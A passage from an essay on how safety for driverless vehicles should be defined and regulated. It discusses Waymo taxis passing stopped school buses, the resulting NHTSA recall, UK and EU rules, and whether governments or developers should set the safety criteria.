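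Another complaint is that safety cases go out of date. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar of researchers and engineers who wanted safety cases to be updated as the software and the evidence from the road change. Because checking a case by hand is slow and developers release new software often, some researchers would write the argument in a form that a computer can evaluate. Others regard a safety case mainly as a way for people to communicate and would keep such calculations separate. A computer could quickly find every claim that rests on an outdated test, but people would still have to decide whether five more cyclists' deaths are acceptable.

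### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Dangerous driving does not always show up in collision figures. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because a child may walk out from in front of it. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a driverless taxi from Waymo, Google's sister company, driving around such a bus. The following month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2,000 vehicles.

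According to NHTSA's opening summary, the taxi first stopped beside the bus. It then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the taxi was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible to the taxi from there. NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

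By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo taxis passing stopped school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. In December, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for the software in 3,067 vehicles because it could cause them to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo reported that it had updated all of them by 17 November, but the district reported more violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation.

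Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so they would not count as failures under a definition of safety based only on collisions. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, in which crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than with human drivers. A fleet can have that record and still pass buses illegally. Suppose, for illustration, that one illegal pass in 50,000 ends with a car hitting a child. Twenty such passes would end without a collision 99.96 per cent of the time, so the lack of collisions is almost no evidence that passing the buses was safe.

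A definition that includes traffic law catches the problem at the first violation. The EU regulation requires vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country where they operate. The British Act has separate tests for whether a vehicle can travel safely and whether it can travel legally, meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. But these legal tests catch only what local law forbids. Britain has no law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus, only guidance in the Highway Code to pass slowly and carefully. A taxi could therefore make a similar manoeuvre there without breaking a specific rule, and an assessor would have to judge whether a careful and competent driver would have done the same.

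### Who may write and change the definition

The people at greatest risk often have the least say. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi and the company earns money from the ride, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't agreed to the risk. In the invented example, 40 of the 55 people whom fleet A saves are car occupants, and all the additional victims are cyclists. If the company asked its customers whether they accept this trade-off, it would leave out the cyclists.

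The British Act requires the government to consult bodies that represent manufacturers and operators, road users and road safety. Members of the public could also respond to the draft statement, and the government held six workshops in three places. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Later revisions also require consultation, but they take effect after 40 days unless either House votes against them. Ministers can therefore revise the statement fairly quickly after an accident. They could also use this procedure to weaken the protection for cyclists, unless one of the Houses voted against the change within the 40 days.

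The best argument for public definitions is that a company should not be able to fit the test to its own product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds rules for cars that park themselves, might allow this. These cars must stop for the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". Under a literal reading, a company whose car cannot detect a crawling toddler could specify a larger child, and the car would pass the tests based on that object. The approval authority may prevent this, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for additional scenarios, but only if its staff think to check for toddlers.

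The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, argued in its comments on the draft EU rules that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety. It also wanted the minimum standard to count serious injuries as well as deaths and to become stricter over time. Common definitions also make it possible to compare companies. If one firm counts deaths per kilometre and another counts violations of its own driving rules, nobody can tell which has the safer cars.

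Developers have good reasons to write some of the criteria themselves. They know where their sensors are weak, and a warehouse robot, a lorry and a taxi need different tests. If the list of tests is fixed, companies may prepare for those tests and little else. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN's technical regulation uses safety cases instead of a single performance measure, and that it took roughly ten years to finalise. Waymo, by contrast, updated its fleet within weeks of NHTSA's first questions, although the update did not end the violations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, treats the new rules as the start of a framework that will evolve.

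Public rules can also contain mistakes that last for years. After an accident, the EU regulation requires a driverless vehicle to aim to stop and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stopped in the safest possible place. The Cruise car in San Francisco did something very similar when it stopped and then pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The regulation does not require the car to stay still until somebody has located everyone involved, although an engineer could argue that the car's second movement broke the rule because no place was safer for the pedestrian than where it had already stopped. The amendment of March 2026 left this passage unchanged.

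It seems best to divide the work between governments and developers. Governments should decide in public whether to protect cyclists as a separate group, which human drivers to use for comparison, and how much additional risk anyone should have to bear. They should do so before a company has results that favour one answer. These questions are about what people owe each other, and technical knowledge, such as how a lidar works, does not help much in answering them. Developers can then propose the detailed tests, provided that the regulator can reject them.

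After an incident, a regulator could let a company tighten its own criteria at once but require public approval to relax them. This would allow a quick response to something like the school-bus violations and would stop fleet A's owners from merging cyclists with pedestrians when the figures came out. But some changes do not clearly tighten or relax the criteria. If a company makes its cars brake more gently, the cars behind are less likely to hit them, but a pedestrian who steps out in front is in more danger. The regulator would have to decide whose safety to consider before it could classify the change.
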